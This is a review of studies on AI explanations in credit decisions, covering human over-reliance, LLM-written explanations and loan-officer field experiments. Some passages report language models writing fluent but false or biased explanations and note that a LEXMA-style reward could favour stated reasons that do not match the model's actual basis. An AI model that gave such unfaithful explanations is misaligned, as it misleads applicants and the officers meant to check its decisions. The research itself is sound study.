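| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Guided chatbot | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Language model | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the control group at keeping a right answer. The language model group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group, but not significantly worse than the chatbot groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who followed the AI more also corrected more of their own mistakes. Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always accepting the recommendation.

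The 11% is a rough figure because each person had at most three chances to defend a right answer against the AI. He and colleagues also added the language model group after the main experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to it. Its members opened the chart of a feature's general effect 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 times in the scripted chatbot group, and used the SHAP plot more. The conversation may therefore not be the only reason they gave in so often.

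Participants typed 1,946 messages, about three each per applicant. Some asked for the assistant's opinion, with questions like "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" A loan officer could easily mistake the reply for a second opinion, although the assistant's explanations came from the model she was supposed to be checking.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the paper's tests found no significant difference in either. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The language model group's trust ratings were, if anything, slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. A lender that compared only stated trust would not have seen that this group abandoned more correct answers than any other.

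The researchers also tried to measure comprehension objectively by comparing the features that people named as most important to their own decisions with SHAP's ranking. The language model group matched that ranking least closely. But someone who understood the SHAP plot perfectly and disagreed with it would also get a low score.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they believed they understood the AI better than they did. People who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the features tended to keep fewer right answers (a correlation of −0.29). This may partly reflect personality, since people who were generally inclined to trust automated systems gave higher ratings and also deferred to the AI more often.

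*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports a second loan simulation, in which stated trust was highest with interactive explanations, followed by contextual explanations, basic explanations and no explanation. The study adds little evidence because only 15 people took part across the four conditions.

### The same numbers as a chart and as text

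The language model in the loan experiment changed both the wording and the choice of explanations. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied the two separately using QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer.

They compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which sets only one feature to a healthy baseline value and records how much the prediction changes. For our invented applicant, it would give 36 points to the collection account and none to her credit use. Participants saw the SHAP results as a chart, and the Occlusion-1 results either as a chart or as a list of short statements, such as that heavy smoking increased the risk by 17.675% relative to a non-smoker. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, rated each explanation from 0 to 10.

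| Rating of the same Occlusion-1 results | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Public: how well they understood | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Public: how much they trusted it | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Students: how well they understood | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Students: how much they trusted it | 6.0 | 5.7 |

Only the difference in the first row was significant. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, but their results do not clearly support this. Keeping the chart and changing its content from SHAP to Occlusion-1 also produced one significant difference out of four. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more.

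The researchers also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant by asking them to choose among four descriptions. The students with Occlusion-1 did best, choosing correctly about 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Because the researchers combined people who had seen charts with those who had seen text on this test, the study shows that text made lay readers feel they understood more, but not whether they did.

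This text also kept every number from the chart. A language model's paragraph usually leaves most of them out.

### A mortgage decision written for two readers

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a language model to make mortgage decisions as well as explain them. Their system, LEXMA, reads an application, writes out its reasoning, condenses this into a short explanation, and then produces a decision to approve or deny.

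The training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 had written for 30,000 applications. It then practised on 15,000 more and received a reward whenever its decision matched the real lender's, so LEXMA learned to agree with lenders rather than to predict who would repay. In the last stage, the researchers trained a separate set of weights for messages to applicants, with rewards for plain language and polite phrases such as "thank you".

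Two kinds of reader then compared its texts with those of the same language model before training:

- Three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years' experience, reviewed ten applications each. They preferred the tuned model's text in 24 of 30 comparisons (80%).
- Online participants imagined that they were the applicant and chose the message they would rather receive. They preferred the tuned model's text in 418 of 536 comparisons (78%). Their average rating for trustworthiness rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, and for satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.4.

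These margins are large, but the two texts could give different decisions. The untuned model's decision matched the lender's on only 63% of applications, fewer than if it had approved everyone. The tuned model for experts matched the lender on 84.5%. In the paper's example, the untuned model approves a loan that the lender denied, while the tuned model denies it. The professionals' ratings changed most, from 2.2 to 3.9, on how well the explanation and the decision suited the file. They may have preferred many of the texts because they agreed with the decision. To test the writing alone, the researchers would have had to compare two explanations of the same decision.

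People's preference for a text also doesn't show that it helps them catch errors. An applicant can reasonably prefer a clear and courteous letter even if the refusal is wrong, and the letter may make her less likely to object. The tuned model's output still differed from the lender's decision on about 15% of applications. A much better test for a lender would have been to show people those cases with and without the explanation and count how many objected. The study also didn't compare the text with a tree or plot.

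The training in tone may have made the applicant version much more lenient. The error rates that Cheng and colleagues report imply that, of the applicants whom lenders had denied, this version denied roughly 70% before the training and 40% afterwards. Cheng and colleagues say that the training left decisions essentially unchanged, because the version's accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy hardly changed because the model also approved more of the applicants whom lenders had approved, who were about three quarters of the total. The version for loan officers still denied about 70% of the applicants whom lenders had denied. The two versions would therefore give opposite decisions for at least three in ten of these applicants, each with a fluent explanation.

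### What the reader of a text cannot see

Suppose a language model receives the SHAP values for our invented applicant and writes: "We declined your application mainly because of an unpaid debt in collection. Your low use of credit counted in your favour, but not enough to outweigh the debt." This matches the plot's bars of +24 and −3. But it suggests that the lender weighed the two facts against each other and that a better record on credit use might have changed the decision. The tree shows at once that nothing about her credit use could have helped.

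With only the text, the officer can check facts such as the debt against the file and question the tone, but she can't see the rule that led to the 40% or the size of either contribution. With the plot, she could at least notice that one bar was eight times as long as the other.

The text may also fail to match the numbers behind it. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. Each received the person's details and the three largest SHAP values. One explanation of a refused loan describes the requested 48 months as the most influential factor and "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The applicant can confirm that she requested 48 months, but she cannot confirm that the length of the loan mattered most.

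Certain values in a person's record tended to trigger plausible but false statements, which the language models sometimes made. Some social groups had those values more often and so received less accurate explanations. When given facts such as a person's sex or age, the language models also explained less to some groups or described them more negatively, although the credit model had never used those facts in its decisions. Withholding the facts mostly solved this second problem, and using a more faithful language model solved the first. A lender would need to do both, and to audit the letters separately from the credit model.

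Software can catch some of the mismatches. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts from the text each feature's rank and value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The checker compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. It would catch a letter that attributed the refusal to our applicant's low credit use, but it would pass the letter above, because "not enough to outweigh the debt" agrees with the table.

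*How good is my story?* (2024) points out that a text faithful to the SHAP values is faithful to the model it explains only if the values are too. It also treats the assumptions that a language model adds to its story as a separate problem, because the SHAP table has no entry to compare them with. An officer who reads only the text has to trust the language model as well as SHAP.

LEXMA has no SHAP table. Its designers hope that writing the explanation before the decision will tie the two together, but the order doesn't guarantee this. The model still has the whole application and its longer reasoning available when it decides, so it can rely on something that the explanation never mentions. The reward in the second stage depended only on the decision, so the model would be rewarded for a right decision even if the reason it gave was wrong. A direct test would be to change the fact that the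 explanation gives as the reason and see whether the decision changes. The published evaluation covers accuracy, style and readers' ratings instead.

### Catching mistakes with written explanations

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's text to plots significantly raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. Experiments that count mistakes have had less encouraging results, though these vary.

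*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations that varied in persuasiveness. With predictions alone, people relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people became worse at distinguishing the two and no more accurate on average. They spent longer on the persuasive explanations, so haste alone is unlikely to explain the result.

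In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with several kinds of help. Those who read a language model's explanations had the highest rates of any group, agreeing with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovering from 47.5% of its wrong ones, which is still less than half.

The kind of task may explain the difference. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is usually on the page, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and notice a bad inference. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation has to allow this sort of checking. A loan officer can't verify a prediction of default in the same way, because the answer depends on what the borrower does later.

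Written explanations could be a particular problem when applicants are unusual. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use and asked them to judge the forecasts. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When the inputs were unlike the data the forecasting model had learned from, the explanations made the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts, apparently by making the strange inputs seem reasonable. Because the judges were language models that had also written the explanations, the result doesn't show how people would respond, but it is a reason to run the test with them.

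The LSAT result suggests that written explanations of loan decisions could be more useful if lenders linked each statement to its source document and showed any decision rule beside the text. The loan officer could then check the facts and see what the model had not used, although the FCA experiment suggests that seeing the rule might also make her less inclined to question it.

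## Field experiments with working loan evaluators

In two field experiments, professional loan evaluators judged applications with the help of an algorithm. The researchers varied whether the evaluators could see the reasons for the algorithm's decisions and how much information they had about each applicant. In both experiments, seeing the reasons helped evaluators improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had a lot of information, but not when they had little.

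### Seventy facts and an explanation

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company. They varied the size of the applicant's file, whether people decided with the machine's help, and whether the machine's decision came with an explanation.

*Better together* (2025), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, where Lu teaches, describes the two files. The small one had 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The large one added about 60 more, many of which loan officers hardly ever see. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, spending on online gaming cards, phone use, and how often the applicant went to cinemas, shopping centres or hospitals.

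| Who decided | File | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | – | nearly 12.8% |
| People alone | Large | 10.6% |
| The machine alone | Large | 5.2% |
| People with the machine's explanation | Large | 3.1% |

When evaluators had the large file and the explanation, their default rate was 2.1 percentage points lower than the machine's and 7.5 points lower than that of evaluators working alone. The article reports the second gap as 7.3 points, which doesn't match the default rates it gives. It also doesn't report the number of evaluators or loans, so the order of these results is more informative than the exact gaps.

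The 7.5-point difference overstates the effect of the explanation, because people working alone also lacked the machine's recommendation. Evaluators who had the large file and the machine's help but no explanation are a more useful comparison, and according to Lu and Zhang's abstract, these evaluators did not improve on the machine's own results. Evaluators who had explanations but only the small file did not improve on the machine either, although their default rate was apparently about 2.5 points lower than that of people who had the small file and no help from the machine.

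Lu and Zhang had expected this combination to work because of the distinction, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They reasoned that a long file would make the task hard enough to require slow thinking, and that evaluators would take the explained machine as a role model. Their analysis of the decisions suggests, more specifically, that when evaluators noticed a new fact, they connected it with other, overlooked facts that could correct the machine's mistake.

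An invented case shows why this might take both the large file and the explanation. Suppose the machine recommends refusing a woman a loan, and the explanation names her frequent visits to a shopping centre. An evaluator with the small file cannot look into the visits. An evaluator with the large file but no explanation has 70 facts to read and no reason to pick out the visits. An evaluator with both may notice that the woman goes there five days a week and has a steady income, and conclude that she works there. The evaluator could be wrong, but the lower default rate suggests that such corrections were right often enough to help.

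### Gender and the gaming cards

The machine also used online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness. Men are more likely than women to play, so its decisions had a gender bias. Evaluators who saw the explanations tended to reduce this bias when they reconsidered the cases, Lu told the W. P. Carey School of Business.

The gap may have narrowed partly because two opposite biases offset each other. In another study of microloan evaluators, which Lu summarizes on his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, he and three co-authors estimated that the evaluators themselves favoured women, partly from preference and partly from beliefs about who would repay. If the machine's use of gaming favoured men, the evaluators' bias could have offset some of that effect. A lender would then have fairer totals but no reason to think that its evaluators had understood the explanation,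 or had noticed an unfair feature and corrected for it.

### What a default rate leaves out

A default rate counts only people who received a loan. Suppose the machine approves 1,000 loans and 52 default, which gives the 5.2% in the table. One team of evaluators refuses 22 of these loans, all of them bad. That leaves 30 defaults among 978 loans, or 3.1%. Another team refuses 69 loans, 23 bad and 46 good. That leaves 29 defaults among 931 loans, also 3.1%. The default rate doesn't show that the second team turned away 46 customers who would have repaid.

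Lu and Zhang also report that people with the large file and the explanations made more accurate predictions, which makes the second pattern less likely. This matters to any lender that wants to repeat the experiment on its own staff, because a lender already knows its default rate but rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

### Overriding the algorithm at the right time

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) counted both kinds of mistake. Their evaluators made a first decision alone, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and the algorithm's rationale was either visible or hidden, which made four combinations.

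Evaluators and the algorithm together made better final decisions than either made alone, for both approvals and refusals. According to Lu's research page, the rationale reduced the benefit of working together when evaluators had limited information and increased it when they had rich information.

The result for limited information resembles that of the FCA experiment, where participants had only six facts about each applicant and did worse when they saw the decision rule. An evaluator with a short file has probably already considered every fact in the rationale, so the rationale gives her little to investigate and may just make the recommendation more persuasive. When the file is long, the rationale can help her decide what to check. Neither experiment tested this interpretation directly, and the FCA participants were members of the public, but it would reconcile two results that otherwise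 seem to conflict.

In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the rationale made them better at choosing when to override the algorithm, without making overrides much more common.

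Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Out of 100 recommendations, 10 are wrong:

| Evaluator | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Cannot see the rationale | 10 | 6 | 4 | 92 |
| Sees the rationale | 10 | 8 | 2 | 96 |

The second and third evaluators override equally often, so a manager who tracked only the override rate would see no difference between them. Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that disagreement had a nonlinear effect, and Lu says too much of it made decisions worse.

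With better-targeted overrides, the lender refused fewer qualified applicants, and approvals that ended in default did not increase significantly. This is encouraging, given that many people in the FCA experiment did not challenge wrong refusals.

### When the algorithm contradicts itself

Evaluators often disagree with an algorithm because they weigh the facts differently. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that such differences led to more disagreement but not to better decisions. For example, an evaluator who always distrusts applicants who don't own a home will regularly override the algorithm, but her decisions won't necessarily be better.

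The more useful cue was what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction, which Lu describes as a rationale that appears internally inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a loan but highlight the applicant's steady income, clean payment record and small loan as points in her favour. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when they saw such inconsistencies, and their disagreements were more likely to improve the final decision.

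An apparent contradiction doesn't prove that the algorithm has made a mistake. Suppose it uses 70 features, the average applicant has a 12% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. The screen lists the six most important features for one applicant, which together lower her risk by 6 points. The other 64 each raise it by only 0.2 points, but together they add 12.8 points and bring her risk to 18.8%. The evaluator sees six good signs and a refusal. The 64 small effects may reflect a real pattern, or they may be mostly noise. Either way, the evaluator has a reason to read this file more carefully than usual.

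The explanation method can also create a contradiction, since different methods often gave the fraud analysts different lists of features for the same payment. A lender that taught its evaluators to look for contradictions would therefore need to check that contradictions still predicted mistakes after any change to the explanation software.

The study varied what evaluators could see, and Lu attributes the benefit to sensitivity to inconsistency rather than scepticism. ASU News introduces the study by saying that loan officers did better when encouraged to question the recommendations, which could mislead a manager into telling staff to be more sceptical. A separate microlending experiment on Lu's research page did test encouragement, using a prompt that presented the evaluators as the main authority in the process. They processed the information more deeply, used the recommendations more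 selectively and felt more responsible. This is a weaker result than better decisions, since the experiment found only that the quality of their decisions did not fall.

### What this means for trees and plots

Lu calls the rationale in the second experiment "key explanatory signals" and mentions the factors that the model highlighted. That sounds more like a list of important features than a path through a tree, and so closer to a contribution plot. But he mentions neither a tree nor a plot, and we know from the account of the first experiment only that the researchers explained to loan officers why the AI had made its decisions. The two experiments therefore support showing reasons to evaluators who have plenty of other information, but they don't establish which form those reasons should take.

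Evaluators may spot a self-contradictory explanation more easily in a contribution plot, where they can see that most of the bars point away from the recommendation. In a decision tree, every condition on a path helps to produce the path's single conclusion. If our applicant with the collection account had an otherwise excellent record, nothing on her path would conflict with the 40%. The evaluator would have to find the conflict by comparing the path with the rest of her file, which participants in the FCA experiment often failed to do.

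A plot of every feature would be less likely to mislead her with a false contradiction, because all the bars would add up to the prediction. But nobody would read a plot with 70 features. Most lenders would show only the longest bars, as in the example above, and leaving out the rest would create some of the contradictions. Adding one bar for "all other features" would at least show the evaluator that 12.8 points of risk came from features without their own bars.

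The two experiments are also not fully independent, because they share two authors, the same kind of work and nearly the same conditions. Evaluators in the second experiment had to commit to a decision before they saw the recommendation, which may have kept them from accepting it too readily. The same rationale could work less well at a bank where evaluators see the score first.

### What officers know that a model does not

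In the shopping centre example, the evaluator improved on the machine's assessment by rereading facts the machine already had. A loan officer can also help by adding knowledge that isn't in the data. Researchers call this soft information when it is hard to record as a number, such as why a business lost money last spring.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the value of human knowledge in credit decisions with 428 firms that sold to other businesses on credit. A platform called Credit2B, on whose advisory board Costello served, gave each firm a credit score and a recommended credit limit for its customers. The researchers gave a random half of the firms a slider set at the recommended limit and invited them to adjust it using their expertise and private information. The firms with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the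 others did.

Customers of the firms with the slider later paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The whole improvement came from private companies with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other borrowers, the two groups of firms did equally well. Where firms faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more future sales. They may have done so deliberately, since a model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for the value of winning a customer.

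None of this required an explanation, because the firms saw a score and a limit without reasons. But Rudin's complaint about opaque scores applies here too. A supplier that knew a customer had just lost a big contract could not tell whether the score already reflected that loss.

Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied how loan officers decide where to seek soft information. He had more than 30,000 loan contracts from a large Chinese lender to small businesses, along with all the recorded facts available to the officers, so he could separate the part of each decision based on those facts from the part based on soft information.

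A machine learning model used the recorded facts much better than the officers did. The officers used only a few of the facts that were useful in the model and concentrated on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. But they also treated these as red flags to ask about. For example, an officer who sees a sudden payment of 400,000 yuan may learn from the owner that he sold a van, which no model could have worked out from the bank statement.

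This may be the strongest argument for using a contribution plot in a credit office. Its longest bars would draw an officer's attention to facts that weigh heavily in the model's score, which she might otherwise overlook in favour of something more striking. But she might then stop looking for red flags of her own. Liu did not show officers any explanations, so his study supports the idea only indirectly.

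### Interviews, incentives and tired officers

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender that had tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back, partly because a cap on interest rates limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and partly to reach a wider range of small businesses.

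The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each loan, as well as the amount, interest rate and term. An officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, together with the employee who prepared the application. The officer then makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit under the officer's terms with the estimated profit under the AI's terms. On average, the officers added value, mainly by changing loan amounts. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the money lent. The researchers then looked for factors associated with good and bad results. The last column of the table gives their estimates in money.

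| What Chen and colleagues examined | Examples of how they measured it | Effect on the officer's added profit | Size per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Longer comments; notes on family support or the reasons for a lawsuit | Higher | about 210 to 450 yuan |
| Conflicting interests and weak monitoring | Officer and borrower from the same hometown; officer behind colleagues in loans approved | Lower | about 580 to 970 yuan |
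| Distrust of the algorithm and fatigue | Requests for facts the AI had already processed; decisions at peak hours or near holidays | Lower | about 230 to 1,430 yuan |

Soft information had smaller effects than most of the problems that reduced the officers' contribution. A lender could therefore gain more by not letting officers decide on their neighbours' loans or work through the evening rush than by spending its whole budget on better explanations.

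One of these measures is somewhat doubtful because it treats an officer's request for facts the AI had already processed as a sign of distrust. In the FCA experiment, participants could find the false collection account only by going back to the facts. Some of these officers may also have been checking for errors, even though the requests were associated with lower profits on average. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers refused good applicants or approved people whom the AI would have turned away and then lost track of. The lender did not vary any of these conditions at random, so a difficult loan might have led to both the extra requests and the lower profit.

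In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans, including defaults, as well as the number they approved. Soft information then added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more harm. Officers held responsible for defaults may feel safer trusting their own judgement, even when the AI's is better. Rewarding good loans also had a drawback among Chan's volunteers, who asked for fewer explanations when their bonus depended on repayment.

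Soft information can also become less useful over time. In *From Signal to Noise*, another experiment on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When this share was 15% to 30%, evaluators made better decisions about qualified borrowers. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so similar that evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and made more mistakes. An interview may remain more useful than a written statement because the officer can ask unexpected questions.

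### A yes or no instead of a score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tried giving loan evaluators less to read, whereas all the explanations so far give them more. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Participants saw no AI output, a raw risk score, or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

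The message with the 50% threshold worked best. Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the raw score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the raw score. When they could choose, over half preferred a yes-or-no message or no AI to the full score.

People can decide better with less information if a precise score would make them too cautious. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 58% chance of repaying. In this experiment, correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, so a specialist with no other information should approve. A cautious one may still refuse. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, she can't tell this applicant from one at 95%, and she is more likely to approve both. Even so, by Dreyfuss and Hoong's figures, the specialists remained about 6 points short of what a perfectly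 rational person could have achieved.

The result depends on the specialists knowing nothing useful that the AI did not know, which is rarely true in the other studies of officers. Under that condition, almost anything that led them to follow the AI more closely would help. The difference between 58% and 95% matters to an officer who has just learned about the sale of the van, because new information should change her mind much more easily at 58%. A yes-or-no message also gives her no chance to spot a contradiction.

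AI improved men's performance nearly four times as much as women's, although the two groups did equally well without it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated which threshold would suit each specialist. They predicted that personal thresholds would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average, and that about 45% of specialists would get a different threshold from the standard one.

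A second trial, which Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, tests that prediction. The plan filed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) called for 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors. In the first stage, each would try five versions of the AI's output. In the second, 100 to 150 people would get a threshold based on their own earlier decisions. Of two comparison groups of 50 to 75 people each, one would get the standard threshold and the other the version that had worked best overall. The measure of success is the share of correct decisions to approve or deny.

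The trial was due to end in June 2025, but no results appear to be public yet, and the July 2025 version of the paper still gives the 2.5 points as a prediction. The results will not show whether a tree or a plot is better, because none of the groups in the trial see the reasons for a score.
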